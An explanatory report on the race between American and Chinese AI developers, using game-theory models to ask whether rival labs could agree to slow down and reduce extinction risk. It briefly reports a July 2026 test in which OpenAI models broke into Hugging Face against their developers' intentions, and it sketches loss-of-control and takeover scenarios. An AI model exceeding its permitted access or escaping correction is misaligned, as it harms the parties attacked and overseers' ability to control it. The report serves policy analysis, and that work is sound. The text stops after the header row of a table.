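# Agreements between rival AI developers in the United States and China to reduce extinction risk

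## The rival developers and how racing could raise the risk of extinction

Frontier developers, also called labs, are the companies and institutes that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Nearly all of them are in the United States or China. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and chips, and both governments take a close interest in who leads.

Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, either because a system escapes its developers' control or because people misuse it. Some leaders of AI companies take this risk seriously, and some of them think competition raises it, since a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. If they are right, an agreement among rivals could lower the risk. Whether American and Chinese developers could reach one depends first on who they are and how competition affects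 them.

### The developers

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users pay to send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and American models as mostly closed. He counts dozens of competitive developers in China and describes a strong preference there for open weights.

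The main American developers, as of early December 2026:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its leading models are closed. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its shares do not yet trade publicly.
- Anthropic makes Claude, also closed. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 at a value of about $2 trillion, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the combined stake of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders at about 10 percent. Earlier in the year it clashed with the Pentagon over military use, as Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, recalls.
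- Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, whose listed parent is Alphabet. Its Gemini models are closed, but Google also publishes an open-weight family, Gemma, as Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* notes. Google is an investor in Anthropic too.
- Meta, the listed owner of Facebook, has published the weights of its Llama models. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, in training a system of its own.
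- xAI makes Grok. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it took the name SpaceXAI in July. Elon Musk holds roughly 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 82 percent of its votes, according to NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* (2026). The US government has signed a deal to use Grok, SlashGear's *4 Tech Brands Owned By SpaceX* (2026) adds.

None of the five developers is state-owned. In August 2026, though, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

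Most of the Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ByteDance is the main exception among these:

- DeepSeek grew out of a quantitative hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still held 67.4 percent after its latest funding round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The round also brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports.
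- Alibaba, a listed e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. It is also the largest outside shareholder of its competitor MiniMax, with 12.6 percent, by the count of WireScreen (2026), a data vendor.
- Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8 percent of its Beijing company, and WireScreen traced 18.1 percent to eighteen government bodies.
- Zhipu, a listed company that also uses the name Z.ai, began at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls it a "state-fund darling" and infers that a branch of China Telecom was its second-largest customer in 2025.
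- MiniMax, also listed, has courted less government money. Its founder, Yan Junjie, holds under a quarter of the shares through his vehicles but controls the company through extra voting rights.
- Xiaomi, a listed maker of phones and household devices, released its first MiMo models only in 2025. Within a year, Gul writes, they carried nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.
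- ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, keeps its strongest models closed. Its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute with state backing, not a company, and publishes open-weight models.

Shareholdings alone do not determine how far Beijing can steer these companies. Founders control DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and government funds are among the minority shareholders. But *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the inflow of public money as a strategic national move. Regulators have also opened a data-security probe into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to a report cited in The Straits Times article *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. A founder with a majority stake could probably promise a rival on his own authority that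 his company would do more testing, but he could hardly keep that promise if the government opposed it.

### From a narrow lead to extinction

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would if no rival were close. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, similarly defines it as competition among developers or states to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk that they release unsafe systems. Speed alone does not prove that a company is racing, because it may be hurrying to meet customer demand, and nobody can observe how it would have behaved without a close rival.

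The fear is that developers with only a narrow lead between them will shorten testing, and that AI capabilities will then advance faster than the means of controlling them, leading to loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

The lead in AI is narrow. In one week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI added two models to its GPT-6 range and xAI released Grok 4.7. Musk said that week that SpaceX would "keep accelerating" and could take first place in about six months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026). 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. A pause could put the smaller Chinese labs out of business. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls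 will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The evidence that a close rival shortens testing is weaker. Testing takes time because evaluators have to probe a model for dangerous abilities and the developer has to fix what they find, perhaps while a competitor's product is already on sale. In 2024, several safety researchers left OpenAI and other labs, complaining that commercial schedules were taking precedence over safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the departures as evidence that developers trade safety for speed. The complaints came from people close to the work, but they do not show how long anyone tested a model or whether a rival was the reason for the schedule.

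*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines the cause more directly. People played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Three treatments varied the maximum private risk, to test whether players responded to the level of risk, their own appetite for risk or their position in the race. As the title states, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. But the players were individuals, without a company's lawyers, board and customers, so the result makes the mechanism plausible without showing how strong it is inside an AI company.

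*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that fear of a shared catastrophe does not restrain racing developers, because the catastrophe cancels out of their decision. In a simplified version of the argument, a developer gains V by building the system first and loses L if its rival does. Whoever builds it, the system causes a disaster of harm D with probability p. If the rival will build it in any case, going first is worth V − pD and waiting is worth −L − pD. The difference is V + L, which does not depend on D, so even a developer that dreads the disaster does better to hurry. This result assumes that the rival will not stop and that p stays the same however carefully the winner works. If either assumption fails, the size of the disaster matters again.

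Competition does not always erode safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. In August 2026, Siegler thought that frontier developers had "sort of paused" without a formal agreement, which suggests that close rivals can hold back, at least for a few weeks.

A race could widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what their developers can check or correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and would draw resources away from safety research. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with less and less human work, could widen the gap further. People would fall further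 behind if each generation of models arrived sooner than the last but took just as long to examine.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, says that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may advance faster than the ability to understand or control them (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). This is informed opinion about the future, and the incidents observed so far have been smaller. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. When OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, they acted against their developers' intentions, but the developers could still stop or correct them.

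The rest of the argument is conjecture. An AI system that nobody could correct might pursue goals that humans stood in the way of, and be skilled enough at planning, hacking or weapons design to wipe them out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that fear of falling behind could lead officials to knowingly accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

In the other scenario, people cause the harm. A group or a state could use a capable model to make a biological weapon, for example, because the developer released it before building adequate safeguards or because someone removed the safeguards from an open-weight copy. Racing adds to the risk in both cases because it leads developers to release models sooner. Neither scenario has to end in extinction. A disaster that kills millions would still leave survivors, and the claim that nobody would survive is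 the least tested part of the argument. A 2023 statement signed by scientists and public figures placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it records their judgement and does not explain how a disaster would kill everyone.

### Two races, each an excuse for the other

The United States and China are racing each other to develop AI, and companies within each country are also racing one another. Domestic competition is as fierce in China as in America. Gul describes Chinese developers as competing with one another as hard as they do with foreign rivals. Tencent, which trains its own models, has invested in all five of the start-ups that WireScreen calls "AI tigers".

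The race between countries is partly a matter of how politicians describe it. Donald Trump told reporters in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," a remark that GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes with alarm. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race". It is less clear that Chinese developers are pursuing the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that industry constraints and Beijing's policy push them to compete in other areas, and Gul sees China as focused more on practical uses than on human-level general intelligence.

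The standard argument against slowing the commercial race is that if American developers stop to test, Chinese ones will not. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy at the institute GovAI, calls such arguments the "but China" bundle in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She thinks much of the bundle rests on anxiety about losing and on selective evidence.

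Amodei wants developers in democracies to slow down. In a September 2026 essay, which Qian quotes, he wrote that they can do so only as much as their lead over China allows, so he wants that lead to be "as large as possible". Under this plan, developers in democracies would have to compete harder with China to ease the race among themselves.

Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) relays the view of Chinese experts from Global Times that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China. The article is poor evidence of American motives, since it is a Russian state outlet repeating a Chinese one, but it is better evidence of what a Chinese developer is likely to hear at home when an American rival proposes that everyone slow down.

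One company's success can also intensify the race between the two countries. After DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong and cheap model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many people concluded that China had caught up, which 80,000 Hours considers only half right.

### Four meanings of coordination

People who call for coordination between rivals may have any of four things in mind, and the sacrifices differ a great deal.

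The least demanding agreement is to share safety information. One developer tells the others about an accident, a flaw in its safeguards or a better way to test. Nobody has to slow down, and all of them may get better at controlling their models. But some of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful, so a developer that shares it may help a competitor catch up. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was still hopeful, and saw "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics".

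Common standards go further by having developers agree on tests that a model must pass or technical rules that it must follow. Because rivals must pass the same tests, none can get ahead by cutting them short. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry, and Siegler notes that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. More modest standards would cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an initiative on trust at the International Telecommunication Union, told Global Times that Chinese and American firms could work with European partners on protocols and safeguards for agents. Standards limit how careless a developer can be, but they don't slow down one that can pass the tests quickly.

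A joint slowdown, usually called pacing, would deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The developers might cap compute, the processing power they use to train and run models, or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that delaying a finished model's public release for more tests does not count as pacing, because capabilities can keep growing inside the lab. Amodei believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Danny Sawyer of Google signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, but he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

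A halt would stop the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until developers could show that they had met some condition. *Pacing the Frontier* does not call for a halt, but its signatories want the tools to slow development if they have to. During a halt, no developer would need to cut its testing to stay ahead. But each would have to trust that no rival was training in secret, when a few months of undetected work could decide who led.

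## Judging whether rivals have reason to cooperate

Two labs may keep racing because neither wants to slow down, or because each would slow down if the other did but doubts that it will. An outsider can hardly tell these situations apart, yet an agreement that works in one may fail in the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish the two situations and work out what would have to change for rivals to agree.

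### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment that RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to the think tank's own work in the 1950s. The police hold two partners in crime, and each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. A lab in this position would hurry even if it knew its rival was being careful.

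In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is stable, and so is both chasing hares, because in either case neither hunter gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such a stable combination a Nash equilibrium. Hunters who trust each other can reach the better equilibrium without anybody forcing them, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is the one in which neither player cooperates.

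People who think a slowdown is impossible usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up their reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will", and quotes one writer who insists that "there is no pause button". RAND has published a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, essentially a stag hunt. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, which might lead the United States to race. But on the same assumptions, they argue, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, so a state that cares about survival should prefer cooperation.

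### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two labs each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0, and a catastrophe lowers each lab's payoff by D. If both are careful, they have equal chances of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. If only one is fast, it wins 80 percent of the time and the risk is 25 percent. If both are fast, their chances of winning are equal again and the risk is 35 percent.

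When both are careful, a lab escapes catastrophe with probability 0.95 and then wins half the time, which is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. It also loses D with probability 0.05. The same arithmetic gives the other three entries:

| Expected payoff to the lab | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 47.5 − 0.05D | 15 − 0.25D |
| Lab is fast | 60 − 0.25D | 32.5 − 0.35D |

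A lab facing a careful rival does at least as well by being careful as by going fast if 0.2D is at least 12.5, which means D is at least 62.5. If the rival is fast, 0.1D must be at least 17.5, so D must be at least 175. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma when D is below 62.5. Between 62.5 and 175 they are in a stag hunt, where each lab's best choice depends on what its rival does. Above 175, each lab should be careful whatever the other does.

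Suppose D is 100. Each lab then expects 42.5 if both are careful and −2.5 if both are fast. If only one is careful, it expects −10 and the fast lab expects 35. A lab therefore does 7.5 better by being careful if its rival is careful, and 7.5 worse if its rival is fast, so it should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to be careful. This threshold falls as D rises, from 87.5 percent at D = 70 to 12.5 percent at D = 150.

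Here, a lab's own caution lowers the risk from 35 to 25 percent even when its rival moves fast, so the size of the catastrophe matters, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A negotiator should therefore find out whether each lab thinks its own caution lowers the risk.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and find the same three regions plus a fourth. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. Each state's decision depends on C, the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win. If the states have equal capabilities, the winner takes everything and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both states race when C is below about 1.6 and both pause when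 it is above about 8.9. Between those values, the states are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls "trust".

The additional region, where the leader would pause but the laggard would race, appears when one state is well ahead. For example, the leader might win 88 percent of the time if both followed the same policy. Under the same assumptions, it would then pause whatever its rival did once C passed roughly 1.35, but the laggard would keep racing until C reached about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". This pattern is consistent with the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where the players who fell behind took the risks. A negotiator may therefore find the leader willing to pause and the laggard unwilling, even if they understand each other.

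Roussel and colleagues also argue that C is rising, pointing to expert statements, opinion polls and the growth of government safety institutes since 2023. Their evidence concerns the perceived danger and doesn't show how large decision-makers consider C to be. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

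### More rivals, more enmity and too much knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the foundational model of the AI race, describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses any level of safety s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

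A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win improves its expected result by se, so the gain is εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster, a loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

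s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution and the probability of disaster is zero. The probability rises to 33 percent with three teams and 60 percent with five. If the five teams halve their enmity, it falls to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity or the number of teams.

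"Racing to the Precipice" finds that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability x, each sets its safety at x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, so the weakest teams take the least care. When every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e. With two teams, a maximum capability of μ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), the probability of disaster is zero when teams know no capabilities, 33 percent when each knows its own, and about 42 percent when each knows both. Leads in the AI industry are narrow, and in the model a leader with full enmity and a lead of only 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk of disaster when all capabilities are known.

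However, extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. The race happens only once, so no team can slow down in response to what it learns.

### What a negotiator can change

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked for the conditions under which companies keep up their spending on safety. All three then worked at OpenAI. They used a table like the one above with letters in place of numbers, and found five factors that make cooperation more likely. At D = 100 in the worked example, they are:

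- High trust, which is the probability a lab gives to its rival being careful. It has to reach 50 percent.
- Shared upside, the value of both being careful (42.5).
- Low exposure, meaning that a lab loses little if it is careful and its rival is not. The payoff here is −10, so exposure is considerable.
- Low advantage, meaning that a lab gains little by going fast against a careful rival. Here it would get 35, less than the 42.5 from returning the care.
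- Shared downside, the harm to both if both are fast (−2.5).

The payoffs determine how much a lab must trust its rival before it has reason to cooperate. A negotiator can use persuasion to change how bad the lab thinks a catastrophe would be (D) and how much it thinks haste raises the risk of one. A negotiator can also increase trust through verification, which lets each party check that the other is keeping the agreement.

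Whether inspections or warnings about extinction would help depends on D. At D = 50, a lab with perfect proof that its rival was being careful would still gain by going fast, with a payoff of 47.5 rather than 45, so inspections would not help unless the agreement also penalized going fast. At D = 100, a lab that fully accepts the danger will still race if it expects its rival to race. More warnings about extinction would help only if they raised D to 175 or changed what the lab expects its rival to do.

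Law and customers can change the payoffs too. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make a company bear more of the cost of its failures. In terms of the five factors, these forces lower the advantage of going fast and raise the value of being careful.

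When a company shows more or less trust in its rival, it gives the rival a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues think some forgiveness could help, because a misread signal could otherwise push both sides back into racing.

### Where real labs differ from the models

The worked example has two labs, but in reality at least a dozen serious labs are competing. Suppose that being careful is a mistake if even one rival is fast, and that a lab needs to be 50 percent sure that all its rivals are careful. With twelve rivals acting independently, it would have to think each one about 94 percent likely to be careful. Assuming independence is too pessimistic, because one government can bind several labs at once, but the calculation shows why two friendly companies that reach an agreement may both still be nervous about the other labs.

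*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule on the share of compute that goes to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to about 4 percent. Only the figures for the common rule are results, because Gan fitted the model to the racing figures, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

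In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a rule that binds every lab.

In Gan's baseline, removing the contest to arrive first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The share is 69 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. These shares fall to 65 and 44 percent when Gan averages over the order in which the model removes the contest and the labs' disregard for the harm they do to one another. A negotiator could therefore look for terms that reduce the reward for arriving first, as well as terms that make labs more careful.

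Labs also make decisions repeatedly, which generally helps cooperation because a lab that breaks a promise can expect its rivals to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

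Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Let the hazard be a single number summarising the danger of racing from the point where capability and safety are level. Among strategies that depend only on the current state of play, racing is the only stable outcome if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Above (1 − g)α, it is no longer stable for both firms to race at all times.

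The middle range is again a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. If the rival is determined to race, the leader would earn about 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing at once, so it races. If the rival would also slow down, the leader slows down and both do better. They also find that faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing.

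The result depends on how quickly each firm notices what the other is doing. If a firm can hide its internal models for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone responds. With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a developer with access like an employee's, could shorten the delay.

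*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), presents a starker model in which a firm that stops cannot restart. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes stable even though it ends in certain disaster. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

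This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who argue that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. In their model, each team chooses only once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can respond only by cutting corners. In a repeated game, it can also respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint itself. An agreement would ideally reveal whether each lab was keeping its promises without revealing exactly how advanced its AI was, but the two are hard to separate because a jump in capability may be the first sign of a broken promise.

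Repeated interaction encourages cooperation only while both sides expect it to continue. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that firms keep interacting indefinitely unless a disaster occurs. But if recursive self-improvement gave the first lab to achieve it a lead that nobody could close, the last few months before that point would resemble a single decisive round, and the threat of later retaliation would deter much less. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about very rapid progress. Both sides therefore have a reason to seek an agreement early, while the threat of retaliation is still strong.

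Labs also disagree about the risk. In the worked example at D = 100, suppose one lab thinks the risk is 10 percent if one lab hurries and 15 percent if both do, instead of 25 and 35. That sceptic would go fast whatever its rival did, at any D below 490. A worried lab that knew this would go fast too, because it would expect no care in return. One sceptic can therefore start a race that the other lab never wanted, and persuading the sceptic would do more good than reassuring the worried lab further.

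Finally, a lab is made up of people whose payoffs can differ. Its investors cannot lose more money than they put in, which limits D as measured in the company's accounts, but the investors and executives would die with everyone else in an extinction. Askell and colleagues assume, as a pessimistic simplification, that companies are driven only by profit, and they expect companies' other motives to push mostly towards care. Fudenberg and Koh likewise say that firms would find pacing easier if they took account of harm to society.

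Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party in the United States also has its own incentives over a four-year election cycle, and may prefer a short-term gain to the country's longer-term interest. A negotiator may accept every number in the worked example and still lack the authority to act on them.

These objections make the models useless for predicting what OpenAI or DeepSeek will do. Askell and colleagues admit that even the basic choice between taking care and neglecting safety is too crude, since care comes in degrees and a company can neglect safety without deciding to. The models are more useful for identifying which fact would change a rival's mind. Someone who hears "we can't slow down because of China" can ask whether the speaker would slow down if China did. A yes suggests that the obstacle is a lack of trust that China will slow down, while a no suggests that the speaker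 expects to gain more by continuing even if China does.

### Whether the United States and China are racing at all

This reasoning assumes that both sides want the same thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, and others argue that the race between countries is partly a product of rhetoric. They say American companies and politicians describe China as racing towards superintelligence, and then use this to justify their own haste. Evidence that Chinese developers and officials care more about practical uses of AI than about superintelligence gives the argument some support.

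Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes the word "lead" as vague. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other used AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to say which capability they mean, how long the advantage would last and what it would let China do. He points out that a country with a better benchmark score would still have to find the minerals, run the factories and train the engineers needed to build drones.

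He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when discussing China he assumes that the state will keep control of it. If a lab could lose control of its system, winning the race would be worth less than the rhetoric implies.

Others reply that the competition exists whatever people call it. Amodei argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they avoided a disaster, could dominate democracies militarily. Roussel and colleagues recount that shortly after the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to a roadmap to superintelligence that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced with more than $53 billion of investment. Perry World House's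 *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a report with RAND, expects the race to intensify as part of a wider strategic rivalry. Bauschard himself accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

Wu's plan is good evidence that at least some people in China want superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that China as a country is racing to build it, because the plan comes from one company that also has cloud services to sell. Chinese and American developers are probably competing, but it remains unproven that Beijing is racing for superintelligence.

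Rhetoric can still matter a great deal because it changes the payoffs that people believe they face. Suppose both labs in the worked example come to value losing at −50 instead of 0. The cutoffs then rise from 62.5 and 175 to about 144 and 312.5. At D = 100, the labs could have cooperated before if they trusted each other, but now they are in a prisoner's dilemma again, even though the technology hasn't changed. Talk of a ruthless opponent also lowers trust. Correcting an exaggerated picture of the rival could undo some of this with little effort, and Askell and colleagues include mistaken beliefs about conflicting interests in their list of things worth correcting.

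But even if the belief that China is racing began as rhetoric, it can become true, because American companies that speed up in response give Chinese companies a reason to speed up as well. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that if the Chinese government believed American companies were close to human-level general intelligence, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the United States gained a lasting advantage. A large American lead, meant as a margin of safety, could convince Chinese leaders that they had little time left to act.

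## Choosing between keeping a lead over China and seeking an agreement

Anyone who wants Chinese developers to slow down or share safety practice must first decide what to do about the American lead. A narrow lead gives American labs a reason to hurry, and a wide one could alarm Beijing. People who take extinction risk seriously disagree about which is worse, and they favour three different strategies:

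- Widen the lead and negotiate from it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, makes this case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, combines a lead with a slowdown among democracies and, as the last step of his plan, coordination with China.
- Slow down at home without waiting for China. ChinaTalk examined this option in December 2026 and concluded that it would cost less than most people expect.
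- Seek an agreement first, because export controls feed the distrust that prevents one. These controls are government limits on selling or sharing technology abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips. Chinese critics of American policy supply much of this argument.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models usually measure how long ago American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, the time Chinese labs will need to match today's best American score. This second gap is a forecast, and it depends on how much compute and talent those labs will have.

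Epoch AI, a research institute, measures the backward-looking gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, and OpenAI's o4-mini, released seven and a half months earlier, scored 144.9. But DeepSeek-V3.2's score is uncertain by about three points either way, and American models released as far apart as January and July 2025 score close to the two ends of that range.

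Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

Other methods give different estimates of the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute put China's leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, though Mozilla also campaigns for open models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* gives six to eight months, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing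 the U.S.–China AI Race* gives only two to three. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said the gap might widen to nine months because Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Epoch AI's average covers the whole period since 2023, so it depends less than the others on any one release.

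### What the American advantage in compute is worth

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of another lab's model. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch AI measured.

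The same estimate implies a price for slowing down. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so the lead should grow with the logarithm of the compute advantage. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25 months per doubling. If American labs have R times as much compute as Chinese ones,

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R.

Each halving of American compute would therefore shorten the US lead by 3.25 months. The distillation estimate of 6.5 months fits the formula too, since 80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings.

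The lead that remained after a cut would depend on how much Chinese labs could still gain by copying. They might go on recovering half the gap, or they might go on recovering 6.5 months:

| American compute kept | Advantage over China | Lead with no copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
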